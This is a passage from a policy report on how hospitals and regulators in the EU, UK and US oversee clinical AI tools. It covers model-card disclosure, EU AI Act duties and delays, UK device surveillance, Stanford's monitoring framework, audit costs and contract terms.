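| Human oversight | Designs the system so that staff can interpret, ignore and stop it | Assigns competent, trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Input data | Specifies suitable data, where appropriate | Makes sure that data under its control are relevant and representative |
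| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Watches the system in use and informs the developer |
| Serious incidents | Investigates and reports to the authorities | Informs the developer immediately |
| Impact assessment | None | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most Annex III uses |
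| Explanation of a decision | None | Owed to the person affected, for most Annex III uses |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on information for deployers, resembles the US HTI-1 rule in places. The developer's instructions for use must state the accuracy the hospital can expect, how the developer measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also describe any changes the developer planned in advance, similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans. But the instructions must cover accuracy for particular groups of patients and details of the training data only "when appropriate", which a developer might interpret as permission to omit them. The fuller technical documentation is for regulators and certifying bodies, so the hospital has no general right to see it.

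Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that staff be able to detect a malfunction, disregard an output and stop the system. It also requires the developer to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In experiments, clinicians often miss an AI's errors despite training, so a hospital could comply and still have little protection against those errors.

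The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for some medical uses. The University of Pennsylvania's cancer model predicts whether a patient will die within six months, so a European hospital with a similar model could delete the log of a prediction just when staff could first check whether it was right. Other laws may require longer storage, and a sensible hospital would keep the logs longer anyway.

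Developers must follow a written plan to monitor a system after release and check that it still complies with the Act. A model card alone doesn't cover this period. Hospitals that have reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. However, the Act doesn't say how far accuracy has to fall before anyone must take action.

A hospital can take on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Moving an alert threshold within the range the developer allows is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. Retraining a model on local patients might, if the developer did not foresee it in the original assessment. This rule could discourage hospitals from the local tuning that made Epic's second sepsis model usable at several sites.

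### Gaps for medical devices

The parts of the EU AI Act that seem most useful to patients mostly don't apply to an ordinary hospital risk score. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could result, how staff will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Both articles cover uses listed in Annex III, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

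Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a patient whom an emergency department's triage software ranks too low could ask the hospital for an explanation, but a ward patient missed by a deterioration score could not. Data protection law gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions, but this usually doesn't cover a score that a doctor weighs with other evidence. Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital only has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, not every calculation inside the model.

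The rules for reporting serious incidents are also different for medical devices. Manufacturers must report harm to patients under the EU's medical device rules within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health. The AI Act requires an additional report only when the incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights.

The device rules require manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious, if the rise could change the device's balance of benefit and risk. This requirement could reveal a gradual fall in a model's sensitivity, but only if somebody recognises the missed cases and counts them.

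### The 2026 Omnibus

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because companies and regulators were not ready for them.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

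A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which may cover many products sold to public hospitals. Until these dates, the medical device rules continue to apply. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements and leave AI rules for them to device law, so the 2028 duties could change before they take effect.

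### Device surveillance and public records in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law of this kind. Great Britain's main safeguard is its rules on *post-market surveillance*, the manufacturer's duty to monitor a device after sale. These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules instead. In Great Britain, manufacturers must have a surveillance plan and regularly review what they learn, more often for riskier devices. They must report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA, within 15 days at most. They must also report significant upward trends in less serious incidents. A manufacturer that corrects or withdraws a device for safety reasons must warn the hospitals that use it.

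These rules are stricter than the ones they replaced, but they have the same limits as the FDA's. They exempt tools that aren't devices, and surveillance depends on what the manufacturer can see, which may be very little if it has no access to patients' outcomes. However, the UK seems to count more software as devices. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a device, whereas most US scribes have no FDA authorisation.

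England's health service also sets two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their software. The manufacturer keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The hospital does the same for its own use of the product, and a clinician must take responsibility for the work. Unlike a model card, a safety case can include hazards outside the model, such as an alert sent to a nurse who has finished her shift.

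Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments and national bodies that deliver public services must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts with them directly. The first part of the record briefly explains, in plain language, what the tool does and why the body uses it. The second part covers who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its output, what data and model it uses, and which risks the body has considered.

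This standard would suit a national programme that scores whole populations, because people may not otherwise know that a score exists. Individual hospital trusts don't have to follow it, though they can publish records voluntarily. A patient in an English hospital therefore can't count on finding a record of the risk score used on the ward.

### One risk score under each set of rules

Suppose a vendor builds a deterioration score into its EHR and sells it to hospitals in Ohio, Bavaria and Yorkshire. The vendor treats the score as exempt from device rules in the United States, but it is a certified device in Europe. The table shows what each hospital could learn without negotiating for it, assuming the EU duties take effect as planned.

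| Question | US until 27 December 2026 | US afterwards | EU from August 2028 | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score predict, and for whom? | Yes | No duty | Yes | Yes |
| Who was in the training data? | Yes | No duty | When appropriate | No specific duty |
| How accurate was it in tests? | Yes | No duty | Yes | The performance the vendor claims |
| How accurate is it for different groups? | Yes, in the vendor's test data | No duty | When appropriate | No specific duty |
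| How accurate is it at this hospital? | Only if someone has measured it | No duty | The hospital has to monitor use | The hospital has to manage risks in use |
| How does the vendor plan to maintain it? | Yes | No duty | Yes | Partly, through the safety case |
| Has the vendor corrected a safety fault found elsewhere? | No specific duty | No duty | Yes | Yes |
| What are the model's weights? | No | No | No | No |

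The American hospital had the most detailed description of the model, but will soon have the least detailed. It would also get instructions and notice of any recall if the FDA regarded the score as a device, so much depends on how the vendor classifies its own product. The Bavarian hospital gets a less detailed description than the American hospital got under HTI-1, but it can expect the developer to keep monitoring the score. The Yorkshire hospital gets a list of hazards and a warning of any serious fault, but possibly no figures for older patients or ethnic minorities.

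None of them learns how accurate the score is on its own wards unless somebody measures it there.

### The case for and against disclosure

Supporters of model cards expect them to improve safety by helping hospitals choose better tools and notice unsuitable ones. Critics usually object that a card describes a model at release, while the harm to patients comes from what the model does on a ward, perhaps years later. Past failures partly support both views.

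Disclosure might have helped with the algorithm that selected patients for extra care, but only if a reader saw why the information mattered. The algorithm predicted medical cost, and a card under HTI-1 would have had to say so. A reader could then have asked whether cost was a good measure of need, without seeing the weights or running any test. But the choice of cost was not a secret, and health systems used such software widely before researchers examined the consequences.

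A card for Epic's first sepsis model would have given a more mixed picture. Epic's reported AUROC would have looked reassuring, though a careful reader might have doubted it after learning that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Even that reader could not have worked out from the card that the model would be barely better than chance at some hospitals. A card written in 2018 also could not have covered the false alerts that came with COVID-19.

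Some harms come from the hospital's own policy. Bonta's letter describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. The clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. A model card might have listed the model's inputs and its accuracy for each group, but the hospital chose to double-book patients rather than, say, phone them and offer a lift to the clinic.

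An example shows how far a card can help a buyer. Suppose the card reports a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 40%, measured at a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition. At the buyer's hospital, only 4% of patients have it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test hospital | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Buyer's hospital, if sensitivity and specificity hold | 24 | 96 | 20% |
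| Buyer's hospital, if specificity is really 80% | 24 | 192 | 11% |

The card lets the buyer predict before signing that about four in five alerts will be false. A buyer without it may believe a salesman who says that 40% will be correct. The hospital can discover that only 11% are correct only by counting its own alerts and outcomes. It can then use the card to show the developer that specificity is ten percentage points lower than reported. Without the card, the hospital would know that it had many false alarms but not whether they were a fault or normal for the product.

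The objection is right about the limits of cards, but those limits are a reason to add monitoring rather than remove the cards. ONC removed the cards without replacing them with monitoring. It also removed the requirement that developers manage their tools' risks, the part of HTI-1 most concerned with what happens after release.

Records of how an AI system is used can reveal things that a description of the model would not. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may be designed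 to pass doubtful requests to a person, so these approvals don't prove that it was wrong. But an outsider can see from the records how much depends on human review, which the companies' own descriptions of their software would probably not have shown.

None of the three jurisdictions gives hospitals routine access to this kind of information about other hospitals' systems. Under the EU's Act, hospitals report what they notice to the developer, and the developer reports to the authorities and warns customers when it has to correct something. The developer has no general duty to tell a hospital in Bavaria that the same score has an AUROC of 0.54 in Lyon. A card with dated results from each site that uses the model, and the outcome definition next to every figure, would answer most of the objection that cards describe only the model at release. The developer would need the hospitals' results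 to write it, and many hospitals don't have any yet.

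## How hospitals organise oversight and what it costs

A hospital learns how accurate an AI tool is on its own wards only if someone there has the job, the data and the time to check. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports, based on interviews with people who work with hospital AI, that most institutions monitored it with ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier. The centre's first rule was to check each model once a year, because that was better than nothing.

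Hospitals have plenty of advice on monitoring AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 frameworks emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Much less of the advice specifies who should check which number, when, and what they should do if it is bad.

### Stanford's framework

Stanford Health Care has tried to settle those details. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide the work into three parts:

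- *System integrity* is whether the software runs without errors, and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have upset it.
- *Performance* is whether the outputs stay accurate as medical practice and the data change.
- *Impact* is whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

For each system, staff write a plan that lists the metrics, the review dates, who must act and what they will do. The purpose is to decide which systems to update, modify or retire.

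Each part can fail while the other two look fine. One Stanford model, in use since May 2025, searches primary care records for patients who may have undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes the next steps. Staff or an online questionnaire ask the patient about symptoms. If there are any, the primary care doctor gets a notification and can refer the patient to a vascular clinic for a blood-pressure test. If the clinic had a six-month waiting list, the software could run perfectly and pick the right patients without helping them much, and only the impact figures would show the problem.

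Stanford has no chief AI officer. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), senior executives sit on the AI committees instead of sending delegates. That probably makes it easier to retire a tool that a department likes, since the executives control the budget.

### A monitoring plan for one tool

Stanford also built ChatEHR, which gives large language models access to a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven "automations" that run on it, each with fixed instructions and a fixed task. One looks for inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care.

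The table shows one possible full plan for the hospice tool. The metrics and percentages come from Stanford, but the review dates, job titles and limits are hypothetical.

| Part | Metric | Review | Who acts | Limit and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Records processed, errors and timeouts | Daily | Data engineer | Over 2% fail: rerun them and tell the hospice team which patients the tool missed |
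| Integrity | Fresh copies of test patients' records, compared with the originals | Monthly | Data engineer | A type of note is missing: pause the tool until the data feed works |
| Performance | Share of flagged patients whom clinicians consider suitable (81%) | Monthly | Lead physician | Below 70%: review 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients by hand |
| Performance | Accuracy on cases that clinicians have labelled | When the language model changes | Data scientist | Worse than before: choose a different model |
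| Impact | Share of confirmed patients referred to inpatient hospice care (20%) | Quarterly | Head of palliative care | Below 10%: find out why, and retire the tool if nobody can fix the cause |

Automation bias could inflate the 81% figure, because clinicians give this feedback after seeing the tool's suggestion. The figure also covers only flagged patients, so the hypothetical plan includes a review of unflagged ones.

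The referral rate is ambiguous too. Four in five confirmed patients didn't go on to inpatient hospice care, but some may have preferred to go home, and Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit. If the rate fell from 20% to 10%, that would be a reason to ask the hospice team what had happened before changing the software.

Each tool needs its own limits. Another ChatEHR automation screens for infections after surgery, and Stanford designed it to flag many patients so that it misses few infections. Its target is for reviewers to confirm an infection in 10% of flagged patients, a rate that would be far too low for the hospice tool.

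### A chat tool with 849 uses

ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record. In under three months, users held more than 23,000 sessions, and Stanford's analysis sorted their questions into 849 clusters of medical tasks. A hospital can't prepare a labelled test set for all of them, so staff analyse the logs to find the common tasks and then check samples.

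Summarising was the most common task, making up about 30% of 23,633 responses over twelve weeks. In a sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 statements per summary that the patient's record didn't support: 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. At that rate, all the summaries together would contain roughly 16,500 unsupported statements. Half of the sampled summaries had at most one, and many of the errors may have been trivial.

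Users' ratings would have made the system look better. Only about 5% of users left feedback, and 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. A doctor who asks for a summary usually hasn't read the whole record, so only a fairly obvious error will lead to a bad rating.

The error count is limited because a language model did the checking, and it looked only for support for what each summary said, so it couldn't detect omissions. Shah and colleagues also recommend tracking how often users open the source documents, because people may stop checking as they get used to the tool.

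### The radiologists' guidance

Few hospitals have a data science team like Stanford's. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) is for ordinary radiology and cancer departments in the UK's National Health Service. It starts with an inventory, which UK regulations have required since October 2024 for software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. Each entry gives the company, brand name, current version, year of first installation and year the current version came into use. The college suggests including other AI devices.

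Each department then appoints someone to run the monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. That person checks what the college calls the three Ps: *people* (whether staff use the AI as intended), *process* (whether it handles every relevant scan promptly) and *product* (whether its findings are accurate).

A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. An emergency department used AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child came in with a brain bleed, but the AI was not authorised for children and did not prioritise the scan. The radiographer had noticed the bleed but assumed the AI would flag it, so the report came hours late. The department kept the tool for adults and changed its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list. An audit of the tool's accuracy on adult scans would have missed the problem,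 because staff had misunderstood what the tool did.

The college also describes an audit of software that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital first runs the software in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians, and calculates the *enhanced detection rate*:

$$\text{EDR}=\frac{\text{cases the radiologists missed and the AI found}}{\text{all confirmed cases}}$$

If a hospital has 200 confirmed cases, and the AI found 9 that radiologists had missed, the rate is 4.5%. The formula doesn't include cases that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so the rate can't be used to work out how many of those remain.

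Once the software is live, the department tracks how often radiologists disagree with the software. The college suggests that a rise in disagreement over pneumothorax cases, for example from 3% to 8% across two audits, could prompt a review of those cases and closer monitoring. It leaves each department to set its own limits.

### Guidance from the US accreditor

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It covers much more than imaging, including scheduling and billing tools. The two organisations recommend that hospitals name a leader with technical expertise, keep the board informed, and check tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients. Where possible, hospitals are advised to use existing quality and safety committees instead of creating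 new ones.

The guidance also recommends reporting AI safety events confidentially to an independent body, such as one of the federally listed patient safety organisations. This reporting covers tools that aren't medical devices, so it could fill part of the gap left by the FDA's system. But it is voluntary, and hospitals can report only the events they recognise.

| | Stanford | Royal College of Radiologists | Joint Commission and CHAI |
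|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Traditional and generative AI across the health system | Imaging devices in radiology and oncology | Clinical, administrative and operational AI |
| Main checks | Integrity, performance, impact | People, process, product | Accuracy, reliability, data quality, outcomes |
| Who is responsible | People named in each plan | A named person in the department | A designated leader, with a governance group |
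| How often | Set in each plan | According to risk, with extra care after updates | According to risk |
| What triggers action | Set in each plan | Limits set by the department | Left to hospital policy |

The Stanford approach is the most useful of the three once a tool is live, because staff agree on the response before they see a bad result. A committee that sets its limit afterwards will be tempted to choose one that lets it keep the tool. For a department starting from nothing, the radiologists' inventory and simple audit are more realistic. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It sets a modest minimum of a fixed schedule, named metrics, and limits that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool.

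The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. The certification builds on 2025 guidance that is not intended to validate the tools themselves, though patients may take a certificate to mean that a hospital's AI is accurate.

### What an inventory can miss

An inventory based on purchases will miss some AI tools. An EHR update can add an AI feature that no committee has reviewed, and an ambient scribe's vendor can add a tool that suggests diagnoses. Clinicians also use consumer chatbots that the hospital hasn't approved. Mui recommends that hospitals review any such use in patient care as a failure of governance and workflow. This seems wiser than treating it only as misconduct, because doctors who expect punishment are less likely to mention that they used a chatbot.

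A single inventory entry can also cover many uses. ChatEHR would be one entry, or eight if its automations were listed separately, but clinicians use its chat window for hundreds of tasks. Stanford's general-purpose chat tool, SecureGPT, offers 18 language models from five companies, and any of those models can change.

### How many hospitals test locally

In a 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, 2025). Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed models of their own.

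*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample for 2024 in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after implementation and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy after deployment. The review describes the 47.4% as a majority, although it is less than half. The two surveys asked about different things, so they don't show whether practice got better or worse. Both also rely on hospitals' self-reports, and "monitoring" could mean anything from checking a dashboard daily to filling in a spreadsheet once a year.

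The link between hospitals' finances and testing is worrying because poorer hospitals need to test at least as much as richer ones. A small rural hospital may have patients unlike those at the academic centres where developers often train models, and it treats too few patients to notice a fault quickly.

### What monitoring costs

Few hospitals have published what monitoring costs them. The most useful figure comes from *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (2022), in which Lu, Sattler and colleagues audited two models at Stanford that identify patients who should discuss their wishes for future care. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. It would cost about $14,000 at $120 an hour, the physician wage that Shah and colleagues use, though not everyone who worked on it was a physician. The time it took may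 matter more than the money, since a vendor could release a new version before the audit of the old one was finished. The estimate also covers only one audit, and a hospital would have to repeat at least part of it.

Stanford pays about $1,500 a month, or $0.16 a query, for the language models that run ChatEHR's chat tool. The paper estimates that the tool saves $2.2 million a year in staff time, assuming each query saves ten minutes. It doesn't give the cost of the staff who maintain the test sets and analyse the logs, so readers can't tell from it how much of the saving goes on oversight.

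A rough calculation suggests why small hospitals struggle. If a clinician reviews 100 cases a month for one tool and spends five minutes on each, the work takes 100 hours a year and costs $12,000 at the same wage. A small hospital has to review about as many cases as a large one to get an equally precise result.

| | Patients per year | Review cost per tool | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | 36,000 | $12,000 | $0.33 |
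| Small hospital | 2,400 | $12,000 | $5.00 |

With 20 tools, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job, not counting time to analyse the results or repair anything. Hospitals can save time by checking low-risk tools less often, as both the college and the Joint Commission advise. The AMA's *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What’s next?* stresses that physicians also need computing experts to set up monitoring, and a small hospital may not employ any.

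### Shared services and monitoring platforms

If much of the cost is the same for every hospital, sharing the work should save money. In a *federated* service, each hospital analyses its own records and sends only the results to a central team, so patients' data stay on site. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests this approach in simulation. The British company Newton's Tree entered a service also called FAMOS in the AI Airlock, a pilot in which the UK regulator, the MHRA, explores how to regulate AI devices. A simulation can show that a service detects the faults its designers planted, but not how well it works with missing diagnoses and mislabelled scans, or whether a busy department responds to its alarms. The FAMOS study found few recent reports on monitoring systems in operation.

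Professional bodies offer a simpler way to share information. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of AI tools in use, so a hospital that finds a fault can look up others with the same product and warn them. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects imaging AI results and information from radiologists' reports, and lets sites compare themselves with others. A hospital with a high rate of false alarms could use it to find out whether other sites have the same problem. But automation bias can make radiologists' reports an unreliable check on the AI.

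An organisation that uses a common set of measures across its AI tools can monitor many of them with the same small team. The University of California, San Francisco, searched the literature for measures, sought agreement on a feasible list and piloted that list on its AI scribe, according to its *IMPACC Monitoring*.

Commercial suppliers also sell monitoring, sometimes as part of the platform that runs a hospital's imaging AI. Their dashboards can reliably count scans and failed runs, but a claim that a platform detects falling accuracy needs stronger evidence. Ideally, an outside team would introduce known faults and record how many the platform finds, how long it takes and how many false alarms it raises. Such independent tests seem to be rare in working hospitals. Until more exist, a hospital should ask for a trial on its own past data, including a period when it knows something went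 wrong.

Where a trust lacks such platforms, targeted manual review can establish that a tool is broadly working, but a small sample will usually miss a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The college therefore goes too far in saying that manual review can provide equivalent assurance on a smaller scale.

### What a hospital needs in its contract

Hospitals buy most of their AI, so what they can monitor depends heavily on the contract. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends explicitly dividing monitoring duties during procurement, and the Joint Commission and CHAI give similar advice. In the United States, the contract will soon matter more because developers of certified software will no longer have to provide model cards.

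Suppliers should notify hospitals before each software update, because every other check depends on knowing which version is running. A British radiology department can't keep its legal register up to date if the supplier changes the software without telling it. The notice should explain what has changed and cover any language model that the supplier gets from another company.

Hospitals also change their own equipment, and the AI supplier needs to know when they do. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that installed a routine upgrade to its mammography software. The AI had not changed, but its recall rate tripled and it flagged nearly half of all examinations. A new threshold for the upgraded images solved the problem. A contract can require the supplier to help check the AI whenever the hospital replaces a scanner or its software.

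The hospital needs a log of each run of the AI system, with the time, version, inputs and output, in a format its own analysts can use. Without these logs, it can't reconstruct what a nurse saw before a patient deteriorated. If they exist only on the supplier's servers, the hospital may lose them when the contract ends, while it still needs them for complaints and lawsuits about earlier patients.

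**Test access.** Stanford can rerun its hospice test cases whenever the language model changes, because it controls the instructions and chooses the model. A hospital with a commercial scribe can do the same only if the vendor provides a test system and keeps the old version available until the hospital finishes testing. The hospital should also have the right to run a new tool in shadow mode before clinicians rely on it.

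**Performance data.** A supplier with 200 customers may know about a fault long before any one of them could detect it. The college suggests asking whether the supplier collects reports of adverse incidents from all its sites and shares them with customers. Hospitals should also ask for accuracy by patient group and how the outcome behind each figure was defined. They should keep the right to share their own results, since a confidentiality clause could prevent a hospital from warning others. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that data-use agreements cover rights over local performance data, and that hospitals reserve the right to audit suppliers' compliance.

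**The right to switch off.** Most hospitals can silence an alert, but doing so may be expensive if they still owe the full fee or the tool is bundled with the electronic health record. The contract should let them suspend a tool for one ward or group of patients, and stop paying while a serious fault lasts. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a system if it fails, including if it loses technical support because the company has gone out of business. For systems that keep learning and that nobody can monitor, it suggests "sunset" clauses, which limit the licence to a short period, after which the tool must pass validation again.

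A large health system may get all of this, but a small hospital negotiating with a dominant EHR vendor probably won't. According to ESG Dive, CHAI has published playbooks with guidance on managing outside developers, but guidance doesn't give a hospital bargaining power. Buying jointly with other hospitals might give it some, and a legal duty on every supplier would too.

### Who should do the work

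Fang and colleagues urge policymakers to consider requiring AI vendors to set up monitoring after deployment. The best argument is efficiency, since the developer knows the model, can repair it, and can build one monitoring system for all its customers. The developer also profits from the sale. But developers seldom see what happens to patients, and they have a financial reason to set limits that their products will meet.

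In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that models should be validated repeatedly at each hospital that uses them, because tests at other sites can't establish that a model is reliable there. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model supports their argument, as it ranged from near chance to moderately good across nine hospitals. Only the hospital has data on its patients' outcomes, and only its staff can see when an alert goes to the wrong person. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, adds that health systems have legal and ethical obligations to manage risks to their patients. But local validation is expensive, and requiring every hospital to validate every tool might leave small hospitals without AI, or with paperwork in place of validation.

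Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank report, argues that many AI devices behave unpredictably in ways that appear only after deployment, so the FDA's review before sale can't be enough. It proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance after deployment. Unlike a hospital, a regulator can require competing companies to report in the same way, and it can act against a product everywhere. But the FDA has no authority over many of the scribes and risk scores that hospitals use, and it would still need somebody to collect the data.

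Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of independent testing laboratories in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024). A laboratory with no stake in a sale could test competing products on the same patients with the same outcome definition, which would end the confusion over sepsis figures. It could also serve hospitals that can't afford their own data scientists. But its results might not hold for other patients or other versions of the product, and a laboratory that depends on developers' fees may not stay independent.

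These arguments are mostly compatible, because they concern different parts of the work. The developer is best placed to test each new version and watch for faults that affect every site. Laboratories could compare products before purchase. The hospital has to monitor outcomes and workflow itself, because nobody else can see them. The main dispute is over who pays and who is accountable when a check doesn't happen. The case for a legal duty on developers is strong here, because they can spread the cost over all their customers, whereas a hospital with 2,400 patients a year can't. That hospital would still have local checks to do, and would probably have to share an analyst with neighbouring hospitals to do them.
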